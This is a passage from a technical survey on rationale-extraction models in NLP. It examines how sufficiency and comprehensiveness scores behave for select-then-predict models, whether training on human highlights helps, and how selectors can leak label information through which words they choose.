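The remaining disagreement is over whether to train on highlights at all, and it matters most when the model is wrong. UNIREX's selector reads the text but not the predicted label, so it cannot directly adjust its selection to a mistaken prediction. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared REFER's correct and incorrect predictions on e-SNLI. When the prediction was wrong, the selections still matched human highlights fairly well (token F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.70), but they accounted for less of the model's confidence in its answer (sufficiency worsened from 0.049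 to 0.157).

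## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness of supervised and unsupervised selectors

REFER's predictor reads the whole text, so an experimenter can measure how much confidence it loses when given only the selection. The predictor in a select-then-predict model only ever receives the selection, which changes what sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores mean. That may be why so few researchers have published these scores for such models. The main exception is the appendix of the UNIREX paper, where Chan and colleagues report them for two such methods, FRESH and A2R, each trained with and without highlights.

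### Why sufficiency is always zero

Suppose the selector picks "acting is superb" from the film review and the predictor then gives "positive" a probability of 0.85. This is also the model's probability for the full review, since the model has no other output. To get the second term of the formula, an experimenter gives the predictor the selection alone, which is the same three words again:

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | selection alone) = 0.85 − 0.85 = 0

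A random selection, or even a single full stop, would also score zero on sufficiency. This is true whether the selector learned from highlights or from task labels, so sufficiency cannot show which of the two is more faithful. Chan and colleagues report 20 sufficiency scores for FRESH, A2R and their supervised versions, and 19 are 0.000. The other, 0.013 ± 0.021, is identical to the comprehensiveness score in the same row and is probably a copying error.

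The score would vary only if an experimenter bypassed the selector and gave the predictor the whole review, which it never receives in normal use.

Comprehensiveness does vary. For a select-then-predict model it becomes

comprehensiveness = p(label | selection) − p(label | rest of the text)

If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.35 for "The plot is thin but the", the score is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. With an ordinary classifier, this would suggest that the selected words drove the prediction. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor uses nothing but the selected words, so the score shows only whether the selector left behind words that would have led the predictor to the same label. A faithful selection from a long review that states its verdict more than once can therefore score close to zero.

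A dominant selector, which determines the label itself, can score very well even when its explanation omits the word that decided the label. In the Iran review, that word is "Iran", but the selector passes on "disappointed", for which the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. When "disappointed" is removed, the predictor receives the rest of the review, including "Iran". It might then give "negative" only 0.30, because the selector never passes on "Iran" and the predictor has therefore never learned to connect it with bad reviews. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is zero, both excellent scores.

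### FRESH and A2R with and without highlights

The version of FRESH that Chan and colleagues tested has no trained selector. It scores words by integrated gradients and passes the highest-scoring ones to the predictor. A2R trains its selector and predictor together, along with a second predictor that takes the full text as input and guides the main one. The supervised versions, FRESH+P and A2R+P, are also trained on human highlights. In the table, each arrow runs from the unsupervised version to the supervised one. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

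| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | FRESH | 0.219 ± 0.057 → 0.175 ± 0.043 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 78.8 ± 6.5 → 79.0 ± 5.2 |
| SST | A2R | 0.283 ± 0.104 → 0.290 ± 0.016 | 0.47 → 0.71 | 79.4 ± 11.7 → 81.3 ± 0.5 |
| Movie Reviews | FRESH | 0.234 ± 0.034 → 0.193 ± 0.062 | 0.48 → 0.90 | 94.0 ± 1.4 → 74.8 ± 12.2 |
| Movie Reviews | A2R | 0.267 ± 0.050 → 0.267 ± 0.076 | 0.20 → 0.89 | 79.8 ± 7.1 → 73.2 ± 0.8 |
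| CoS-E | FRESH | 0.037 ± 0.036 → 0.013 ± 0.021 | 0.39 → 0.70 | 24.8 ± 3.5 → 20.4 ± 0.7 |
| CoS-E | A2R | 0.014 ± 0.021 → 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.33 → 0.68 | 21.8 ± 1.3 → 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| MultiRC | FRESH | 0.176 ± 0.029 → 0.000 ± 0.013 | 0.48 → 0.78 | 64.5 ± 3.4 → 38.4 ± 5.3 |
| MultiRC | A2R | −0.010 ± 0.029 → 0.011 ± 0.024 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 36.4 ± 0.0 → 41.4 ± 8.7 |
| e-SNLI | FRESH | 0.120 ± 0.075 → 0.143 ± 0.072 | 0.54 → 0.78 | 72.9 ± 8.7 → 73.4 ± 12.9 |
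| e-SNLI | A2R | 0.053 ± 0.048 → 0.182 ± 0.097 | 0.30 → 0.77 | 52.7 ± 14.1 → 77.3 ± 0.7 |

Overlap with the highlights rises in all ten rows, usually by a lot. The evidence that this gain in plausibility reduces comprehensiveness is weak. Comprehensiveness falls for FRESH on four of the five datasets, but most of the FRESH results are not robust, and A2R shows no such pattern.

Several of the changes are too small to mean much. On SST, FRESH's comprehensiveness fell by 0.044. If each ± is the standard deviation across the three training runs, the standard error of that difference is

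√((0.057² + 0.043²) / 3) ≈ 0.041

so a fall of this size could easily be chance. The same calculation for Movie Reviews gives a fall of 0.041 with a standard error of 0.041. On e-SNLI the rise of 0.023 is less than half its standard error. A2R's rise on e-SNLI is about twice its standard error, which is still not much with three runs on each side.

### Predictors that had stopped working

The fall on MultiRC, from 0.176 to 0.000, is far too large to be chance. However, the task score fell from 64.5 to 38.4 at the same time. MultiRC has two labels, and a predictor that always gives the same one has a macro F1 of

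p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of questions for which that answer is right. With p at 0.57, this comes to 36.4, the score of the unsupervised A2R model, which did not vary at all between runs. That predictor had almost certainly collapsed to a single answer, and FRESH+P was not far from doing so. A predictor that ignores its input gives the same probability with or without the selected words, so its comprehensiveness is zero for every possible selection. The 0.000 is therefore evidence of a failed predictor and tells us nothing about the selected words.

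All four select-then-predict models have the same problem on CoS-E. They scored between 20% and 25%, where guessing among the five possible answers gives 20% and an ordinary classifier reached 64%. FRESH+P still gets 0.515 on CoS-E in the normalized faithfulness score that Chan and colleagues use for ranking, slightly above the 0.492 of their own DLM-FP, because an automatic zero on sufficiency counts as near-perfect.

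The human highlights are unlikely to have caused these failures, because predictors in other experiments evidently learned from selections of this kind. The supervised model that Carton and colleagues trained on MultiRC was as accurate as their unsupervised one. A BERT pipeline by DeYoung and colleagues, with a predictor trained on the human highlights, reached a macro F1 of 0.633 on MultiRC and 0.860 on Movie Reviews. The problem was probably something in the FRESH+P set-up.

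The selection lengths may partly explain this. Chan and colleagues average their results over ERASER's five cut-offs. A text in SST has about 19 words, so the top 1%, 5% and 10% leave the predictor with two words at most. Annotators marked about 35% of the words in SST and 11% in Movie Reviews. Fixed lengths do stop a method from gaining sufficiency simply by selecting more words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly deletes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation, and compares the results with random deletions of about the same size. But an average over five lengths mixes predictions from one word with predictions from half the text, and a reader would see only one selection.

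In the e-SNLI row for A2R+P, the token F1 and the task score are both 77.31 ± 0.72. Two different measurements are very unlikely to match exactly in both average and spread, so at least one is probably a copying error. The apparent 25-point gain in task score may therefore not exist.

FRESH and FRESH+P also probably differ in more than their use of highlights. FRESH+P's overlap scores are identical to those of UNIREX's DLM-P on every dataset, including the spreads, which suggests that the same highlight-trained word tagger supplied the words for both. If so, the comparison is between words chosen using a classifier's gradients and words chosen by a tagger that never learned the task. A2R and A2R+P are more closely matched, and A2R+P's comprehensiveness is lower than A2R's only on CoS-E, where the predictors were guessing.

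So these results are good evidence that highlights make selections more plausible. They are poor evidence about faithfulness in either direction.

### What counts as a high score

Even with working predictors and more training runs, a comprehensiveness of 0.175 or 0.219 would be hard to interpret without a baseline for the same model. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random words as a baseline. On Movie Reviews, deleting random words from the input of a BERT-based classifier gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for the words with the highest attention weights and 0.187 for those chosen by LIME. On FEVER, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random words. The FRESH and A2R results have no such baseline.

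Another reference point is the model's response to an empty text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define the "null difference" as the drop in probability when the model loses the whole text:

null difference = p(label | full text) − p(label | empty text)

They then measure both scores against it. With sufficiency defined as a drop, as it is here, their formulas become

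normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

and they keep both results between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.85 for the selection alone and 0.80 for an empty text. A sufficiency of 0.05 looks excellent. But the null difference is only 0.10, so normalized sufficiency is 0.5, which means that the selection restored only half of the confidence that the text had added.

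This normalization made a large difference on WikiAttack, a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Annotators highlighted the attacks, so harmless comments have no highlights. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, which made these empty highlights look almost perfectly sufficient. Their sufficiency was much lower after normalization. Normalization would also identify the failed predictors on MultiRC and CoS-E, whose null difference must be close to zero.

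A harder problem arises when two scores come from two different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that simply add up four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both output 1 when all four features are present, and in both cases the weights are a perfect explanation. Now delete the features one at a time, starting with the most important:

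| Features deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the first model's output | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Drop in the second model's output | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model has higher comprehensiveness only because it relies on fewer features. Real models differ in the same way. Edin and colleagues found that, on a single dataset, the highest score any ordering of the words could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the average maximum for the first model but mediocre for the second.

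Training on highlights changes which words the predictor learns from, so it may well change how many words the predictor relies on. Comprehensiveness could then rise or fall without any change in how well the selection represents the prediction. The same objection applies to the comparison of DLM-P and DLM-FP in the previous section. Edin and colleagues list the work by Resck, Raimundo and Poco among eleven studies whose comparisons it affects.

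One remedy is to find the lowest and highest possible scores for each model and text, then report where the actual score lies between them. The search tries every order of deleting the words when the text is short, and keeps only the few most promising orders at each step when it is longer. In tests on twelve language models, this correction sometimes changed which model ranked as more faithful.

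### The ERASER baselines

DeYoung and colleagues published no faithfulness scores for select-then-predict models, but their task scores are a rough substitute. If a predictor gets the right label about as often from the supervised selector's words as from the unsupervised selector's, the two selections are about equally adequate for the task. The joint model in the table is their version of the 2016 design. The table gives task scores, with token F1 in brackets.

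| Dataset | Joint model, unsupervised | Joint model, supervised | BERT pipeline, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 (0.32) | 0.914 (0.29) | 0.860 (0.15) |
| FEVER | 0.718 (0.00) | 0.719 (0.23) | 0.877 (0.81) |
| MultiRC | 0.648 (0.00) | 0.655 (0.46) | 0.633 (0.41) |
| CoS-E | 0.476 (0.00) | 0.477 (0.33) | 0.344 (0.52) |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 (0.38) | 0.917 (0.69) | 0.733 (0.70) |

Training the joint model on highlights changed its task score by at most 1.4 points. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, the unsupervised selector found none of the highlighted words (its training had failed on at least two of these datasets), yet the predictor did just as well without them. The predictor may have been able to get the label from other parts of the text. Or neither version of the model may have made much use of the selection, for instance because the claim or question alone revealed a lot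 about the label. Equal task scores are consistent with both explanations.

In the e-SNLI row, the supervised joint model and the pipeline agree with the highlights almost equally well, but their task scores are 18 points apart. The pipeline selected individual words on e-SNLI, so the gap can't come from being limited to whole sentences, which DeYoung and colleagues suggest is why the pipeline generally did worse. A better explanation is that the pipeline's predictor was not trained to handle the selector's mistakes, whereas the joint model's predictor had learned to work with its own selector. The joint model's predictor may also have learned to infer label information from which words were selected.

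Selection length complicates these comparisons too. Recall divided by precision gives the number of selected words for each highlighted word. In Carton and colleagues' matched BERT models, this ratio on e-SNLI is about 2.6 for the unsupervised selector and 1.6 for the supervised one. The supervised model was about one point less accurate, but it predicted from far fewer words and might have been more accurate than the unsupervised model at equal lengths.

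### Whether highlights contain what a predictor needs

In 2020, Carton and colleagues tested whether a predictor would have enough information if a selector copied human highlights perfectly. They scored the human highlights themselves on six datasets, using four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, each trained on full texts.

The highlights often scored poorly. When RoBERTa received only the highlighted words, its probability for the predicted label dropped by 0.23 on average on e-SNLI and by 0.15 on MultiRC. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 on the six datasets. On five of them, sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier. A more accurate model can therefore make the same highlights look less faithful.

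Some of the low scores come from incomplete annotations. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, an annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and RoBERTa's confidence fell to almost nothing when it was given only the highlight. Other low scores come from the model's limitations. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. The annotator marked only those two words, which are enough for a person to spot the contradiction, but RoBERTa could not detect it from the two words alone.

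A drop in confidence also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. When RoBERTa received only the highlights, its confidence fell by almost the same average amount on MultiRC and SST, but its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. Carton and colleagues then trained new models on highlighted text alone, which is close to the predictor's situation in a pipeline. Accuracy on highlights improved on four of the six datasets, and on three of those it exceeded that of a model that read full texts. They judge that highlights work well for the predictor on FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews, less clearly on e-SNLI, and badly on SST and WikiAttack.

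So on several datasets the highlights contain what a predictor needs, provided the selector reproduces them closely enough, and how closely it must do so depends on the task. In the same study, randomly deleting highlighted words worsened sufficiency slowly on film reviews and WikiAttack, where highlights tend to repeat the same evidence, but quickly on the three datasets that pair a text with a question or a claim, because there the highlighted words often depend on each other.

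The 2021 paper by Carton and colleagues puts numbers on this for BERT. On MultiRC, accuracy from highlights stayed above accuracy from the full text until about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, so a selector needs a recall of at least 60% to bring any benefit. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI the required recall was above 90%. Their supervised selectors fell short on all three datasets:

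| Dataset | Recall needed to beat the full text | Recall of the supervised selector |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | about 60% | 53% |
| FEVER | over 90% | 77% |
| e-SNLI | over 90% | 76% |

This largely explains why training on highlights makes selections look much better to people but hardly helps the predictor. Token F1 gives equal weight to missed and superfluous words, but missed words reduce the predictor's accuracy more. When Carton and colleagues penalized missed words more heavily, accuracy improved on MultiRC and FEVER. Their most accurate model on MultiRC combined this heavier penalty with selecting whole sentences. It reached a recall of 78% and an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with an accuracy of 67.0% for the standard supervised model. However, it also marked words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones, so its predictor could use all of the text and the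 guarantee no longer applied.

### Testing a model on texts with missing words

An ordinary classifier's confidence may fall simply because text with gaps is unfamiliar to it, which weakens both faithfulness scores. On e-SNLI, BERT trained on full texts has an accuracy of 89.7% on full texts but only 73.9% on the human highlights alone. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full and highlighted text, its accuracy on highlights rose to nearly 100%. They consider 73.9% too low, because the model was unused to incomplete text, and nearly 100% too high, probably because the highlights leak the label. The true value of the highlights therefore lies somewhere in a range of about 26 percentage points, which is wider than most of the differences between methods in this literature.

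How the other words are removed also matters. When BERT had trained only on full texts, replacing these words with its placeholder hurt accuracy more than deleting them. After training on highlighted text, the two methods gave almost identical results.

In a select-then-predict model, unfamiliar input is a problem for comprehensiveness rather than sufficiency, because the predictor has trained on selections but not on the rest of the text. A predictor that has learned from fragments like "acting is superb" may not respond sensibly to "The plot is thin but the", and comprehensiveness depends on that response. A supervised selector may make this worse. If it reliably selects sentiment words, the predictor will have trained on almost nothing like the remaining text, and its output for that text could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the evidence there. Training a separate predictor on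 the leftover text could show whether it still reveals the label, but that would measure the information in the text rather than the behaviour of the original model.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which randomly blank out parts of a word's vector instead of removing the whole word. In soft sufficiency, the chance of keeping each part equals the word's importance score, and in soft comprehensiveness it equals one minus that score. A word with an importance of 0.7 therefore loses about 30% of its vector in the first test and 70% in the second. The soft versions help with methods that give graded scores. They match the ordinary scores when a mask contains only ones and zeros, because each word's vector is then either kept whole or removed entirely.

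Despite these problems, both scores remain in use, including for large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to examine how removing attention layers affects explanations. It chose them because they favoured more faithful explanations in a comparison with four other measures and take little compute. This kind of justification is limited because, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out, showing that a score is reliable does not show that it measures the right thing for a given purpose. Here the purpose is to learn how training on highlights affects the selector, but for select-then-predict models both scores are computed from the predictor's output.

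### Choosing highlights by their sufficiency

Some human highlights help the predictor and others mislead it, so one could train the selector only on the helpful ones. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly from the human highlights in 26% of cases, and in about a quarter of those it would have answered correctly from the full text.

Carton and colleagues tried this under the name "selective supervision". During training, they gave the predictor each human highlight and checked whether it produced the gold label. The selector learned from the highlight as usual if it did; otherwise, they set the highlight loss for that text to zero. The table compares their best model for each dataset without and with this filter.

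| Dataset | Accuracy | Token F1 on helpful highlights | Token F1 on unhelpful highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 71.2% → 71.0% | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| FEVER | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.57 |
| e-SNLI | 90.1% → 88.8% | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.45 |

Overlap fell on both the helpful highlights and the others, and accuracy fell too. If the method had worked, overlap would have improved on the helpful highlights and stayed the same or fallen on the others. Carton and colleagues suspect that the filter left too little training data. The selector may also be unable to predict from a text alone whether a person's highlight for it would help BERT.

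In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens examined the link between sufficiency and learning more broadly. They trained four models of about BERT's size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of six classification tasks. They expected highlights with good sufficiency to be easier for a word tagger to reproduce and to help a classifier more when its attention was trained on them.

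The results supported neither expectation. Sufficiency had no clear relation to how well a tagger learned to predict the highlights, which is also what a supervised selector has to learn. Across the six datasets, BERT gained somewhat more from highlights with better sufficiency, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from significant (p = 0.33), and the correlations for the other models were even weaker. Whether highlights helped depended on the model. Training attention on them improved BERT's average score on six of the 14 tasks, and the improvement was consistent on five. GPT-Neo's average score also improved on six tasks, but not consistently on any.

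The results for individual texts even showed the opposite. Highlights helped BERT most at recognizing arguments about unfamiliar topics. On that task, the trained model was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words more than the value of the highlighted ones, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

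At least part of this surprising result is arithmetic, though, because the scores track the probability of the gold label. If a model gives the gold label a probability of only 0.10 on the full text, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.10, however useless the highlight is. The highest scores can come only from texts where the model was confident in the gold label. ERASER's definition uses the predicted label instead and avoids this effect.

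The scores also depended on the model. On average, BERT was less confident when it received only the highlighted words, while ModernBERT was more confident. A developer who removed "insufficient" highlights before training a selector would therefore discard different ones depending on which model scored them.

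## Whether selections trained on human highlights carry hidden label information

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how the predictor responds to words, so they cannot show whether the selector revealed the label by choosing those words. In the Iran example, 54% of the reviews containing "disappointed" were negative, compared with 90% of the reviews in which the selector picked that word. The extra 36 points came from the selector's choice alone. Researchers call label information carried by the choice of words label leakage.

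### A definition of label leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

p(label | selected words) = p(label | selected words, and this selector chose them)

If the selector doesn't leak label information, the words it reveals should lead to the same prediction as they would if a random process had revealed them at the same positions.

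They also define feature leakage, in which the choice of words gives information about the words left out. Their smallest example uses two independent numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

| First number | Second number | What the selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First number is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second number is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second number is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

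A first number of 1 should not be enough to tell whether the sum is 1 or 2. But this selector passes on the first number only when both numbers are 1, so a predictor that has learned this pattern always answers correctly, even with five of the eight numbers hidden.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the selected words. This condition is so strict that even the rule "keep every sentence that contains a sentiment word" breaks it, because a gap then reveals that the missing sentence contained no such word. By this standard, practically every selector that reads the whole text leaks, including FRESH. For supervised selectors, it is therefore more useful to ask how much they leak and in what form.

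### Selecting words without leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues also offer a method that provably never leaks, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It keeps the input hidden from the selector and reveals it in steps:

1. The selector picks a first feature (a word or a patch of an image, say) without having read anything, using the same probabilities for every input.
2. It reads what it has picked and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it picks another feature based only on what it has read so far.
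3. It cannot take back a feature. When it stops, the predictor receives everything the selector has read.

The selector's choices can't reveal anything about the rest of the input because the selector never had access to it.

The blind first step is hard to avoid, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose a rule always picks exactly one word, and is more likely to pick the third word when that word is "superb". It must then be less likely to pick some other word, so the chance of picking that other word depends on the third word. When the rule picks the other word, the predictor doesn't receive the third word, but the selection leaks information about it.

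Oosterhuis and colleagues ran an experiment with ten binary features and calculated the best predictions any selector could make without leakage. Four existing methods did better than this limit, which proves that they leaked. One of them, TabNet, predicted perfectly from two features, which the formula for the label makes impossible without leakage. Another, REAL-X, adds noise to the mask during training to discourage leakage, but still exceeded the limit.

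A second experiment resembles the Iran review more closely. One number determined which of the others mattered, so a selector had to use it. In one version of the task, a method called INVASE included that number in only 41% of its selections, while SUWR always included it. SUWR also made better predictions on new data, perhaps because leakage gives a model more ways to overfit.

These experiments used artificial data and small images, and text would be harder. In a centred picture of a shoe, the same few patches are usually a good place to start, but the verdict in a film review can appear anywhere. A selector that picked one word at a time would also need about 70 steps to select as many words as annotators highlighted in an average ERASER review.

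SUWR also conflicts with training on highlights. Annotators can read the whole text, so whether they mark "the acting is superb" may depend on the rest of the review. A selector that copied their highlights perfectly would then leak label information by definition.

### Predicting the answer from the mask or punctuation

Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much the choices of real selectors reveal about a model's answer. They took only the masks, not the words, from three select-then-predict models, none trained on highlights. They then used a separate neural network to try to predict each model's answer from the masks' ones and zeros. The 2019 model in the table replaces REINFORCE with a form of sampling that gradients can pass through. Two cells are empty because its training failed.

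| Masks from | SST-2 | IMDB | AGNews | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 59.7% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| 2019 model | 62.8% | – | 42.4% | – |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 54.2% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

The clearest result is for the 2016 model on IMDB film reviews, where the positions of the selected words predicted the model's answer 69% of the time. FRESH revealed less than the jointly trained models on the first three datasets, as expected, since its selector gets no feedback from the predictor. Its 52.2% on SST-2 is too close to chance to mean much. The chance figures are also correct only if each model gives every answer equally often. If FRESH answered "positive" for 52% of the sentences, a network could do just as well by ignoring the masks and always guessing "positive".

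In a second test, the network received ten numbers for each selection: counts of eight characters such as commas and dashes, the number of capital letters, and the length. Jacovi and Goldberg compared its accuracy with the accuracy it reached using the same ten numbers from the full text. On AGNews, accuracy was 41.4% from the full text, 46.8% from the 2016 model's selections, 47.7% from the 2019 model's and 43.3% from FRESH's. On IMDB, it was 51.2% from the full text, 57.8% from the 2016 model's selections and 52.5% from FRESH's. So these numbers predicted the label better when they came from the selections than from the full texts, even though the selections contained fewer words. The gains may not come from punctuation, because the length of the selection is also a property of the mask.

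Jacovi and Goldberg note that the results don't prove that the predictor uses these signals, only that "there is no guarantee that it doesn't". A predictor could ignore the mask and use the meaning of "superb", as a person would.

A mask that predicts the label doesn't prove leakage in the formal sense either. For example, a SUWR selector might always open the last sentence first and stop if it finds clear praise. Short selections would then tend to come from positive reviews, so the mask would predict the label. But someone who had read the selected sentence would learn nothing more about the label from knowing that the selector stopped there.

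### How highlights teach a selector about labels

An unsupervised selector can develop a code with the predictor, in which its choice of words signals the label. Human highlights can introduce a different code, because annotators usually know the label when they mark the words. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) model this by making the probability of a highlight depend on both the text and the label.

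A selector has to predict highlights for new texts without being told the label. The probability that it is trying to learn is therefore an average over the possible labels:

p(mask | text) = Σ p(label | text) · p(mask | text, label)

A selector needs an estimate of the label to reproduce human highlights well if annotators would mark different words for different labels, but not if they would mark the same words regardless. How much a supervised selector learns about labels therefore depends largely on how researchers collected the highlights, and e-SNLI is an extreme case.

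### The highlighting rules in e-SNLI

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed annotators each pair of sentences together with its label and asked them to highlight the words that were essential to it. The rules differed by label, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that covers the dataset, sets them out in full:

| Label | First sentence | Second sentence |
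|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word | Optional |
| Contradiction | At least one word | At least one word |
| Neutral | Not allowed | At least one word |

Camburu and colleagues meant their highlighting rules to stop annotators from confusing the two sentences and to filter out bad explanations. But the rules also mean that a pair with no highlights in the first sentence is always neutral.

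The three labels are about equally common. According to *NILE* (2020), a study of explanations for this task, the creators of the underlying SNLI dataset asked workers to write one second sentence for each label. Someone who sees only whether the mask contains a word from the first sentence can therefore get every neutral pair right and guess between two labels for the rest:

accuracy = 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3

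The same sum can be done in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Three equally likely labels carry log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once we know whether the first sentence is empty, nothing remains uncertain for the neutral third of pairs, and one bit remains for the others:

information in the mask = 1.585 − (1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1) = 0.918 bits

By comparison, the 69% accuracy on IMDB masks shows only that those masks carry at least 0.11 bits of information about the label, assuming the model gave both answers equally often.

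These e-SNLI figures are minimums, since highlights in the second sentence are optional for entailment but required for contradiction. If annotators left the second sentence unmarked in 30% of entailment pairs, the mask would identify those pairs as entailment too. Accuracy would rise to (2 + 0.3) / 3, or 77%, and the information to 1.03 bits.

Some of the label information in the mask may also be in the words. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a network predicted the label correctly 67% of the time from the second sentence alone, partly because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" were common in contradictions. The label can be predicted from the mask with the same accuracy without any words, but only the information the mask adds to the selected words counts as leakage.

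The choice of which words to select often adds a lot of information about the label. In one neutral pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the second says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. Suppose the selection is "mother" and "daughter", both from the second sentence. These words would fit any of the three labels, depending on the first sentence. But a predictor that has learned that a selection with no words from the first sentence means "neutral" can infer the label anyway.

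### What a selector must decide to copy the rule

A selector that copies this rule must determine whether the pair is neutral before deciding whether to pick anything from the first sentence. Suppose annotators highlight "woman" in 80% of similar pairs that are not neutral, and the selector picks a word when its probability of being highlighted is above 0.5. If the selector gives "neutral" a probability of 0.2, the probability that "woman" is highlighted is (1 − 0.2) · 0.8 = 0.64, so it picks the word. If it gives "neutral" a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.40, and it drops the word. The mask therefore shows whether the selector's estimated probability of "neutral" was above or below 0.375.

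If the selector wrongly decides that a pair is neutral, it withholds the first sentence, and the predictor can hardly correct the mistake. A dominant selector makes this kind of hidden decision, and here the annotation rules directly require it. A reader would find the selected words sensible and have no reason to suspect that the empty first sentence affected the prediction.

A selector's mask will usually carry less information about the gold label than the annotators' masks did, because the annotators were told the label and the selector has to guess it. If the selector correctly judged whether a pair was neutral 90% of the time for each label, the rule would predict the label with 60% accuracy, and the mask would carry 0.48 bits of information about it, which is still a lot for a mask.

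In other datasets, the highlights reveal even more about the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* uses one in which the task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument, and the highlight is the argument. An empty highlight therefore means "no argument", so the mask completely determines the label. The same is true of the versions in which a model must detect whether a sentence names a person or a place. Similarly, harmless comments in WikiAttack have no highlights.

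Jacovi and Goldberg describe a general form of this code, in which the selector can signal a label by leaving out the evidence for every other label. DeYoung and colleagues avoided one likely instance when they adapted FEVER for ERASER. They kept only claims that the evidence supports or refutes and dropped those labeled "not enough info", for which annotators would presumably have had nothing to highlight.

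### Shared highlights in MultiRC

In MultiRC, each highlight belongs to a question, and the model judges each proposed answer to that question separately. For example, one passage says that Susan had five friends and called all of them. When the question is how many people she called, the highlighted sentences are the same for the correct answer, "5", as for a wrong number. The human highlights therefore can't be used to tell a true answer from a false one to the same question. They could still carry a little information across questions, for instance if questions with longer highlights had more true answers.

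Training a pipeline selector on these highlights rewards it for finding the sentences that bear on the question, not for working out whether the answer is true. The resulting selection is fairly close to the honest summary that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, although it would still leak label information in the strict sense because the selector also reads the words it leaves out.

Joint training can bring label information back, since the task loss also affects which words the selector picks. Glockner and colleagues found signs that the single sentence their model selects depends on the label. They counted how many content words from the question and the answer also occurred in the selected sentence. When the model judged an answer to be true, the selected sentence usually shared many words with the answer. The difference in overlap between sentences selected for "true" and "false" was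 especially clear after training on highlights.

A sentence that repeats the proposed answer may be real evidence for it, and a reader can see the repetition, so selecting that sentence isn't necessarily leakage. But Glockner and colleagues' model picks the sentence that gives the most confident prediction, so its choice depends on the label by design, even though the human highlights do not.

### Film reviews highlighted to justify a label

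The highlights in ERASER's Movie Reviews come from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). Under its guidelines, annotators had to justify why a review was positive or negative by marking the words that would most encourage someone to see the film, or most discourage them if the review was negative. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, always in support of the gold label.

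Many of the reviews mix praise and criticism. If "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" is labeled "positive", the annotator should mark the praise. If the same text were labeled "negative", the annotator following the same guidelines should mark "the plot is thin".

Some made-up numbers show how much this can reveal. Suppose 1,000 reviews praise the acting, and 700 of them are positive. Annotators mark the praise in 80% of the positive reviews, where it supports the label, but in only 2% of the negative ones. They mark it 560 times in positive reviews and 6 times in negative ones. Then

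p(positive | the review praises the acting) = 0.70

p(positive | an annotator marked that praise) = 560 / 566 = 0.99

This is label leakage by the formal definition, but a test on masks alone might miss it, because praise and criticism can appear in the same places. The selected words also look ordinary. Detecting the leak requires comparing the label's probability with and without the knowledge of who chose the words, as the EVAL-X test in the next section tries to do.

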